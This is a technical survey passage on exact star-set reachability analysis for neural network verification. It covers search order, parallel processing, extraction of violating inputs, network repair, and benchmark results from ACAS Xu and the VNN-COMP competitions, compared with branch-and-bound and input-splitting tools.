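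Bak and colleagues compared the two orders on their 180 ACAS Xu instances, again with a limit of ten minutes each, using the Copy sign test and none of the later optimisations. Breadth-first search solved 90 instances and depth-first search solved 124. (Their text rounds the second figure to about 120.)

All 34 additional instances are violations of φ2. On network 2-2, for example, depth-first search found a violation in 0.7 seconds, while breadth-first search reached the ten-minute limit. In these instances, breadth-first search spends all its time on the earlier layers and never tests an output, whereas depth-first search tests its first output after a single pass through the network.

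When a network is safe, the program has to check every path whichever search order it uses, so the times are similar. For φ3 on network 1-1, breadth-first search took 561 seconds and depth-first search took 526. Neither order solved any of the 45 instances of φ1, all of which are safe.

How soon depth-first search finds a violation depends on how many paths contain one and where those paths are. If 60 of 421 output stars violate a property and the program tests them in random order, it finds the first violation after about seven stars on average. Depth-first search instead tends to finish neighbouring paths one after another, so the program can spend a long time in a safe part of the input set. Five of the 39 unsafe instances of φ2 still reached the time limit.

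*Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) combines the two orders. Its program finishes one layer for a single set, then follows each resulting piece to the output in turn. The recursion is only as deep as the number of layers, but the program has to store all the pieces that one set produces in each layer. It stores the corners and faces of polytopes instead of stars.

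On a controller for landing a rocket, with nine inputs and 100 ReLUs, this program used 62% to 70% less memory than Yang and colleagues' earlier method and was 3.6 to 6.8 times as fast. The order of work is only part of the reason, because before each layer the program also over-approximates the outputs that a set can still reach, and discards the set if all of those outputs are safe. Yang and colleagues did not measure the two changes separately. On 11 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, where the whole analysis usually took only a few seconds, time and memory use hardly changed.

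### Sharing the work between processors

Because stars do not depend on each other, several processors can work on them at once. Tran and colleagues divide each layer's incoming stars among the processors and start the next layer when every processor has finished. For φ4 (φ3 in their numbering) on network 2-8, the total time fell from 790 seconds on one core to 80 seconds on ten, almost the ideal tenfold speed-up.

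With 90 cores, the same instance took 31 seconds, only 2.6 times faster than with 10. This is probably partly because there were too few stars to keep all the cores busy. The first layer receives a single star, so only one core can work on it, and even the last layer produces only 421. The cores also have to wait at the end of every layer until the slowest star is finished.

Bak and colleagues avoid this waiting by giving each thread its own list of stars to propagate through the network. The threads regularly publish how many stars they have left. If one runs out, the others move some of theirs to a shared queue, and the idle thread takes stars from there. This works well with depth-first order because no thread has to wait for a layer to finish.

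They tested this on φ2 with network 4-2, which is safe and has 484,555 paths. One thread on a laptop took 655 seconds. A server with 48 physical cores took about 15 seconds, which is roughly 44 times faster, but part of this gain came from the server's faster processors. On each machine, each doubling of the number of cores roughly halved the running time, up to the number of physical cores. Running two threads per core gave a much smaller speedup. Even with all cores busy, the program spent about 90% of its time on the neuron steps and the rest on tasks such as managing the shared data.

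With 12 threads on the laptop's six cores, the program solved all 180 instances within ten minutes, compared with 166 using one thread. The speed-up was less predictable for unsafe networks because the threads start in different parts of the input set, and any of them may find a violation early. For φ2 on network 2-9, the time fell from 94 seconds to 2, a far larger drop than dividing the work among six cores could produce. On network 3-6, it rose from 2 seconds to 5.

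Some stars take much longer to process than others, so dividing them equally among workers at the start, though simpler, would divide the work unevenly. Drammis, Berwick and colleagues (2024) measured this variation in *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions*, using networks that classify images of handwritten characters. They made each sign pattern of the first layer a separate task, in which a worker had to find all the regions that the deeper layers create within that pattern.

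Task times varied more than Drammis and colleagues had expected. In a network with two layers of 15 neurons, the average was 43 seconds with a standard deviation of 30. Patterns with more active neurons took longer, because their images have more dimensions and the second layer can cut them into more pieces. The team therefore used a shared pool, from which each worker takes a new task when it finishes the last. With $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ sign patterns at 43 seconds each, one worker would need about 16 days and 99 workers about four hours. For their smallest networks, they measured a speed-up of about a hundredfold with 99 workers.

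### Reading the verdict

Once a star has passed the last layer, the program checks whether it contains a forbidden output. The program writes the inequalities of the forbidden region in terms of $\alpha$, adds them to the predicate $P_i$ of output star $i$, and uses an LP to test whether any $\alpha$ satisfies all the constraints. If no output star has such an $\alpha$, the network is safe. If at least one does, the network is unsafe, and the $\alpha$ found by the LP gives a counterexample input $c + V\alpha$, where $c$ and $V$ belong to the original input star.

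A forbidden region may also consist of several parts. If a property requires two inequalities to hold, an output violates it by breaking either one, so the program has to test each star twice, once for each inequality. Tran and colleagues write the overlap of an output star with the forbidden region as a single star, but this is correct only if the region is convex. Otherwise, the overlap needs one star for each part.

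In the example network, the forbidden region $v \ge 1.5$ is a single inequality. The output is zero on $\Theta_1$, on $\Theta_2$ and on the negative halves of $\Theta_3$ and $\Theta_4$. It reaches at most 0.5 on $\Theta_6$ and on the positive half of $\Theta_4$. That leaves two stars:

- On the positive half of $\Theta_3$, $v = -2\alpha_2$, so the new constraint is $\alpha_2 \le -0.75$.
- On $\Theta_5$, $v = \alpha_1 - \alpha_2 + 0.5$, so the new constraint is $\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 \ge 1$.

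Both have solutions, so the network is unsafe. For the first star, an LP that maximises $v$ could return $\alpha = (1,-1)$. Running the network on this input gives $y = (0, 2, 0.5, 0)$ and $v = 2$, which confirms the violation.

The safety check takes little time compared with computing the output stars. In Tran and colleagues' ACAS Xu tests, it took about 5% of the total time on average. If a program keeps the output stars, it can check further properties with the same input set in little extra time. But it must then either give up some of the memory that depth-first order saves or write the stars to disk.

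### Finding every violating input

The same constraints also describe all inputs that cause a violation. If $\bar P_i$ is $P_i$ with these constraints added, the violating inputs are the union of the stars $(c, V, \bar P_i)$.

The union of these input stars contains every input that produces a forbidden output. If $c + V\alpha$ is such an input, then $\alpha$ satisfies the predicate of at least one output star, say the $i$-th, and that star's point at $\alpha$ is the network's output. Since this output is forbidden, $\alpha$ satisfies $\bar P_i$, so the input belongs to $(c, V, \bar P_i)$. The union contains no safe inputs, because any $\alpha$ that satisfies some $\bar P_i$ gives an input whose output is forbidden.

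In the example, the input star is the square itself, so the constraints give the violating inputs directly. The positive half of $\Theta_3$ contributes a quadrilateral with corners $(1,-0.75)$, $(1,-1)$, $(0.5,-1)$ and $(0.25,-0.75)$. $\Theta_5$ contributes a triangle with corners $(0.25,-0.75)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(0.5,-1)$. The two regions share an edge and together cover about 5.5% of the square. The network outputs 1.8 at $(0.5,-0.9)$, inside this area, and 1.4 at $(0.5,-0.7)$, just outside it.

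On network 2-8, 60 of the 421 output stars violated Tran and colleagues' modified property. Assembling the 60 input stars took 0.99 seconds, while computing the output stars took 790 seconds on one core.

A program that must find every violating input cannot stop at the first violation. It can still discard a star early if an over-approximation proves that all the star's outputs are safe, as Yang and colleagues do. The program then no longer computes the full output set, but the set of violating inputs remains exact. If one counterexample is enough, random simulation is often faster than either method, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes it as NNV's first step.

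Yang and colleagues use the complete set to repair networks. They take the corners of each violating input region, move the corresponding outputs to the nearest safe values, and add the corners with their corrected outputs to the training data. They then retrain the network and rerun the exact analysis, repeating both steps until the analysis finds no violations and the network is accurate enough.

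Of 45 networks trained for collision avoidance and similar to those of ACAS Xu, 11 violated at least one of three properties. The method repaired all 11 in 2 to 14 rounds. Accuracy fell for only one of them, by 0.31 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues choose corners because they argue that the worst violation must occur at one, since the network is affine on each region. This is true if the same side of the forbidden region is nearest to all the outputs, but not in general. For example, if the outputs fill a forbidden square, all four corners lie on its boundary and the worst violation is in the middle. The corners may then be poor training examples, but the repeated exact analysis would still detect any remaining violations.

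## Measured performance and when to use exact splitting

Tran and colleagues published the first timings of exact stars in 2019. They compared exact stars with two other exact methods on 17 safe ACAS Xu instances: Reluplex, which looks for a violation with a modified simplex solver, and their own group's earlier method, which stores polyhedra instead of stars.

Exact stars were on average 18.9 times as fast as Reluplex, with individual results ranging from 4 to 62 times. They were more than 70 times as fast as the polyhedron method, which is a lower bound because that method reached its one-hour limit on seven instances.

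Stars and polyhedra both ran on 90 processor cores, so the 70-fold speed-up over polyhedra comes from the method. The 18.9-fold speed-up over Reluplex compares 90 cores with one, because Reluplex cannot use several. The star method therefore occupied almost five times as much core time as Reluplex. Tran and colleagues also ran their method on a single core for the property they call φ3 (φ4 in *Reluplex*) on network 2-8. It took 790 seconds, while Reluplex took 653.

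They also tested five MNIST digit classifiers with 140 to 4,000 neurons. The task was to find the largest change to every pixel of one image for which a method could still prove that the classification stays the same. On the smallest network, the exact method reached 0.0058 before it ran out of memory, and the over-approximate star method reached 0.0048. On the other four, the exact method hit a one-hour limit without producing a value, while all the over-approximate methods produced one.

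### The 2020 comparison

The optimised program of Bak and colleagues, nnenum, changed the picture for ACAS Xu. They compared it with three other tools on the 180 instances of properties φ1 to φ4, all on the same laptop with a limit of ten minutes per instance. Marabou is the successor to Reluplex and can use several cores. Neurify encloses the outputs with linear bounds and splits the problem when the enclosure is too loose. NNV ran its exact star method. The table shows how many instances each tool solved:

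| Tool | φ1 | φ2 | φ3 | φ4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum, 12 threads | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 180 |
| Neurify | 45 | 38 | 45 | 45 | 173 |
| Marabou, 12 workers | 15 | 24 | 32 | 41 | 112 |
| NNV, exact | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 | 90 |

The slowest instance for nnenum was φ1 on network 4-6, at 408 seconds.

Neurify was much faster on φ1, and Bak and colleagues call it the clear winner there. On network 1-1 it took 0.1 seconds, while nnenum took 10. The property forbids clear-of-conflict scores above 1500, but on that network the score stays below 1, so a very coarse enclosure is enough to prove it. Exact splitting still goes through every path, however far away the forbidden region is. Bak and colleagues also find the property strange, because the system compares scores with each other and their absolute values don't matter.

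On the other three properties, nnenum was generally faster when the analysis took more than about two seconds. For φ3 on network 3-6, for example, nnenum took 1 second and Neurify took 151. Neurify's seven timeouts were all on φ2, and nnenum solved five of those seven instances in under 30 seconds. Neurify was faster on some instances, such as φ2 on network 1-9, where it took 11 seconds and nnenum took 29.

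The remaining properties each apply to one network. Bak and colleagues let these runs go on for much longer than ten minutes (times in seconds, with a dash for no result):

| Property | Verdict | nnenum | Neurify | NNV, exact | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ5 | Safe | 13 | 12 | 671 | 1,969 |
| φ6, first input box | Safe | 67 | 3 | 6,230 | 12,425 |
| φ6, second input box | Safe | 76 | 1 | 7,612 | 17,755 |
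| φ7 | Unsafe | 5,948 | 804 | – | – |
| φ8 | Unsafe | 0.7 | 64 | – | – |
| φ9 | Safe | 88 | 393 | 12,576 | 15,235 |
| φ10 | Safe | 12 | 1 | 457 | 2,795 |

In the φ9 row, the most informative one for exact splitting, NNV and nnenum went through the same 338,600 paths, but nnenum was about 143 times as fast. Part of the speedup comes from the savings in linear programs, and part from differences between the implementations, such as NNV being written in MATLAB. Neurify was faster than NNV on this property but slower than nnenum, so a comparison with NNV alone would make exact splitting look like the slower approach.

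A fourth tool, ERAN, combines zonotopes with mixed-integer programming and took 318 seconds on φ9. It first divided the input box into 6,300 regions, a number hard-coded for this one property. The 318 seconds do not include the time its developers spent finding that number.

Bak and colleagues concede that they may have overfitted their optimisations to ACAS Xu, though they expect other control networks of similar size to behave the same way. For large perception networks, they recommend over-approximation with refinement instead of path enumeration.

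### Competition results in 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons come from the annual verification competition, which runs every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* and the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues, the tools that use stars placed as follows. The table includes α,β-CROWN, the winner in both years, for comparison:

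| Tool | Place in 2025, of 7 | Place in 2026, of 13 | ACAS Xu in 2025, of 186 | ACAS Xu in 2026, of 186 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 186 | 186 |
| vibecheck | – | 2 | – | 186 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 110 | 177 |
| n2v | – | 8 | – | 118 |
| nnenum | 6 | 11 | 186 | 183 |

The time limit for an ACAS Xu instance was just under two minutes. nnenum tied for first place on this benchmark in 2025. In 2026 it left two instances unsolved and received a penalty on a third.

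The overall placings are a poor measure of exact splitting, partly because tools take part in different numbers of benchmarks. A tool's total is the sum of its scores on all benchmarks, with up to 100 points for each, and it gets no points for a benchmark it skips. In 2026, α,β-CROWN took part in 24 benchmarks and nnenum in 13.

Penalties also lowered nnenum's score. In 2026, it solved 841 of 1,080 instances of safeNLP, a sentence-classification benchmark. That would have earned about 78 points, but 54 penalties reduced its score to 2.9. A penalty can mean a missing counterexample as well as a wrong verdict, so these don't show that the star computation made 54 errors. A year earlier, nnenum solved 976 instances of the same benchmark with no penalties. Without any penalties in 2026, its overall score would have risen from 489 to about 617, and it would still have placed 11th. Missing benchmarks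 and unsolved instances therefore lost it more points than penalties did.

NNV's overall rank in 2025 depended on how one benchmark was scored. On CIFAR-100, an image benchmark with 200 instances, NNV reported 190 properties as proven, while α,β-CROWN submitted counterexamples for 29, so the two tools contradict each other on at least 19 instances. Under the main scoring rule, NNV received no penalty and got the full 100 points. The organisers also calculated the scores with a small tolerance for rounding in counterexamples. Under that rule, NNV received 19 penalties and no points on this benchmark, and it changed places with nnenum in the overall ranking. The disputed verdicts may not come from star sets, since NNV also has a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

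Most of these tools combine several techniques. For example, vibecheck uses linear bounds and mixed-integer programming as well as stars and zonotopes.

The individual benchmarks are more useful than the totals. The table shows the number of instances solved in 2026:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Instances | nnenum | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 183 | 186 |
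| TLLVerifyBench | 2 | 32 | 14 | 32 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 1,080 | 841 | 1,080 |
| SAT ReLU | 2–100 | 100 | 31 | 100 |
| Collins RUL CNN | 400–800 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| CORA | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 22 | 152 |

Having few inputs helps but does not guarantee success. The TLLVerifyBench networks have only two inputs, but the largest has 67 million parameters. nnenum solved every Collins instance despite their hundreds of inputs. NNV and n2v did too, which suggests that over-approximation is enough for many of these instances.

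The SAT ReLU benchmark is hard by design because its networks encode logical formulas, much as the NP-completeness proof in *Reluplex* does. The verifier nnenum proved three of the 50 safe instances.

### Approximating first

Both nnenum and NNV now try an over-approximation before splitting exactly. If the over-approximate star method, which bounds each unstable neuron's output with a triangle, proves the property, no split is necessary.

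The two-layer example network shows what this can save. Its output is $v = \max(0, w)$ with $w = y_2 - y_3 + 0.5$, and the exact method needs seven cuts and eight stars to find that the largest output is 2. Over the whole square, $z_2$ ranges from $-2$ to 2, so the upper edge of its triangle is $y_2 \le (z_2 + 2)/2$. For neuron 3 the triangle gives $y_3 \ge 0$ and $y_3 \ge z_3$. Averaging the two lower bounds gives $y_3 \ge z_3/2$, and therefore

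$$w \;\le\; \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 + 2}{2} - \frac{\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + 0.5}{2} + 0.5 \;=\; 1.25 - \alpha_2 \;\le\; 2.25.$$

The approximation gives an upper bound of 2.25 on $v$, which proves that $v$ stays below 2.5 using one star and no cuts. $v$ also stays below 2.1, but the bound is too loose to prove it, so a staged tool would have to refine its approximation or switch to the exact method.

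How often the first stage succeeds depends on the instances. In 2019, the over-approximate star method proved 14 of Tran and colleagues' 17 instances on a single core, usually in about 6 seconds. In 2020, Bak and colleagues found that it proved only 68 of their 180. No over-approximation can establish that an instance is unsafe, and 45 of the 180 are, so the method proved about half of the safe ones. It also saved little time, because exact splitting solved most of the same instances quickly. The largest difference was on an instance that took 1.2 seconds with the over-approximate method and 3.1 with exact splitting.

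Later timings of nnenum suggest that the staged approach gives the largest speedup when the network's outputs are far from the forbidden region. Between 2020 and the 2026 competition, nnenum's time for φ1 fell from 10 seconds to 1 second on network 1-1, and from 408 to 29 seconds on network 4-6. For φ2 on network 4-2, where the outputs come closer to violating the property, it fell only from 125 to 68 seconds. The competition machine had more cores than the laptop, which should help on both properties, so the extra speedup on φ1 probably comes from the approximation.

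### Branch-and-bound

A simple staged tool runs a full exact analysis if its approximation fails. Branch-and-bound alternates between approximating and splitting. It computes a bound on the output, and if the bound is too loose, it splits the problem in two and computes a new bound for each part. It discards a part as soon as the bound proves that part safe, so it splits only as far as needed to check the property.

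In the example network, one cut is enough to prove that $v$ stays below 2.1. On the side where $z_2 \ge 0$, the triangle for neuron 2 is no longer needed, because $y_2 = z_2$. With $y_3 \ge z_3$ this gives

$$w \;\le\; (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2) - (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + 0.5) + 0.5 \;=\; -2\alpha_2 \;\le\; 2.$$

On the other side, $y_2 = 0$ and $y_3 \ge 0$, so $w$ is at most 0.5. This answers the question using two pieces, while exact splitting produces eight.

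The choice of neuron matters, because cutting at neuron 1 or neuron 3 instead would leave one side with the old bound of 2.25. The exact method requires no such choice, since it cuts at every unstable neuron and the order does not affect the result.

α,β-CROWN, the most successful tool of this kind, calculates its bounds by passing linear inequalities through the network on a GPU. It can split at neurons or divide the input ranges. For φ2 on network 4-2 it took 3.9 seconds in 2026, compared with nnenum's 68. In both years, the organisers noted that the best tools combined GPU-based linear bounds with branch-and-bound.

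Branch-and-bound can still run into the same explosion. If the forbidden region is close to the reachable outputs, the bounds may become tight enough only after the tool has split most of the unstable neurons and computed many bounds that settled nothing. This may be why exact enumeration beat Neurify on φ9 in 2020. Today's tools also time out on some problems. In a study that supplied one of the 2026 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN attempted 60,000 robustness proofs for image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on about 5% of them overall and on 14% for the hardest network.

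### Halving the input ranges

Some tools refine their bounds by halving the range of one input at a time. Each part is a box, which is easy to store and to bound. But the cuts are always parallel to the axes, so they usually don't line up with the boundary between a neuron's active and inactive inputs.

Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes the larger of two numbers. Its inputs $x$ and $y$ range from 0 to 1, and its output is

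$$\max(0, x) + \max(0, y - x) = \max(x, y).$$

The first neuron is always active. The second is active where $y > x$ and inactive where $y < x$. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.

However often a tool halves the ranges, one box will contain the corner $(1,1)$. Let its width be $p$ and its height $q$. Over this box $y - x$ ranges from $-q$ to $p$, so the second neuron is unstable. The upper edge of its triangle gives

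$$\max(x, y) \;\le\; x + \frac{p\,(y - x + q)}{p + q},$$

which is largest at the corner, where it equals $1 + pq/(p+q)$. For the whole square this is 1.5. For a box with sides of 0.5 it is 1.25, and for one with sides of 0.125 it is 1.0625. The bound approaches 1 but never reaches it, so halving never finishes the proof. (Hjort and Rezine's formula for the same bound omits a small term, which does not affect the argument.) If the limit were 1.1 instead of 1, a finite number of halvings would be enough.

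A single cut along $y = x$ solves the problem, because the network's output is $y$ on one side and $x$ on the other, and neither exceeds 1. Exact splitting makes this cut at the second neuron.

Hjort and Rezine add such cuts to a method that works with boxes. Their tool, DCut, rotates the coordinates so that one axis is perpendicular to the cut, then encloses each half in a box in the new coordinates. The new box is larger than the half it encloses, and in the example the bound is still 1.5 after the first pass. But the first pass establishes on which side of the cut the neuron is active. DCut uses this to run the analysis again in the old coordinates and gets a bound of 1. A star does not need the second pass, because it stores the cut as a constraint.

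In deeper layers, one straight cut through the input set may not fix a neuron's sign, because the boundary bends wherever an earlier neuron switches between active and inactive. DCut therefore uses a lower and an upper linear bound on the neuron and can create three parts: one where the neuron is certainly active, one where it is certainly inactive, and one where its sign is still unknown. Exact splitting avoids the third part because it has already fixed the signs of all earlier neurons on each star.

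On ACAS Xu, Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal, a tool that halves input ranges. DCut needed fewer parts in 93.5% of the instances. On one instance of φ3, it proved the property with 64 parts, while ReluVal used 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.6% of the instances, because it solves linear programs and ReluVal does not. The number of parts is therefore a poor predictor of running time, and the same caution applies to comparing star counts with the number of boxes or branches in another tool.

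Halving also works well in practice when there are few inputs and the property holds with some margin. PyRAT, which can split the inputs of smaller networks, solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances in 2026.

### When to choose exact splitting

A branch-and-bound tool is now the better first choice for a single yes-or-no question about a network, even on ACAS Xu. Exact splitting is worth considering when the number of stars will be manageable and the user needs more than one verdict.

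The number of stars is most likely to be manageable if the network has few inputs and a moderate number of neurons, typically a controller with up to about ten inputs and a few hundred ReLUs. The input set should also be small. Property φ7 covers the entire input space of an ACAS Xu network, and nnenum took 99 minutes to find a violation of it, although the network has only five inputs. For image networks, exact splitting is realistic only for very small perturbations. A quick way to check in advance is to bound all the neurons once with a box or an over-approximate star. If only a few neurons might be unstable, an exact run has a good chance of finishing.

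Exact splitting is more attractive when there are many properties to check on the same input set. Properties φ1 and φ2 are an example, since both concern a distant and much slower intruder. On network 4-2, nnenum took 124 seconds for the first and 125 for the second, and it went through the same paths both times. A program that kept the output stars could have checked both properties after a single run. Keeping the stars also helps if the requirements are likely to change. A branch-and-bound tool would have to start again for each new property, because the parts it discarded were proven safe only for the old one.

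Some tasks require the output set itself. In a control loop, the exact outputs at one time step become part of the input to the next. Someone repairing a network may need every input that violates a property, and a single counterexample gives little idea of how large the unsafe region is. The exact stars provide both the output set and the full set of violating inputs.

Developers of approximate methods can also use exact results on small networks as a reference. In the 2019 test on MNIST, for example, the exact result showed that the limit found by the over-approximate star method was lower than the network's true limit.
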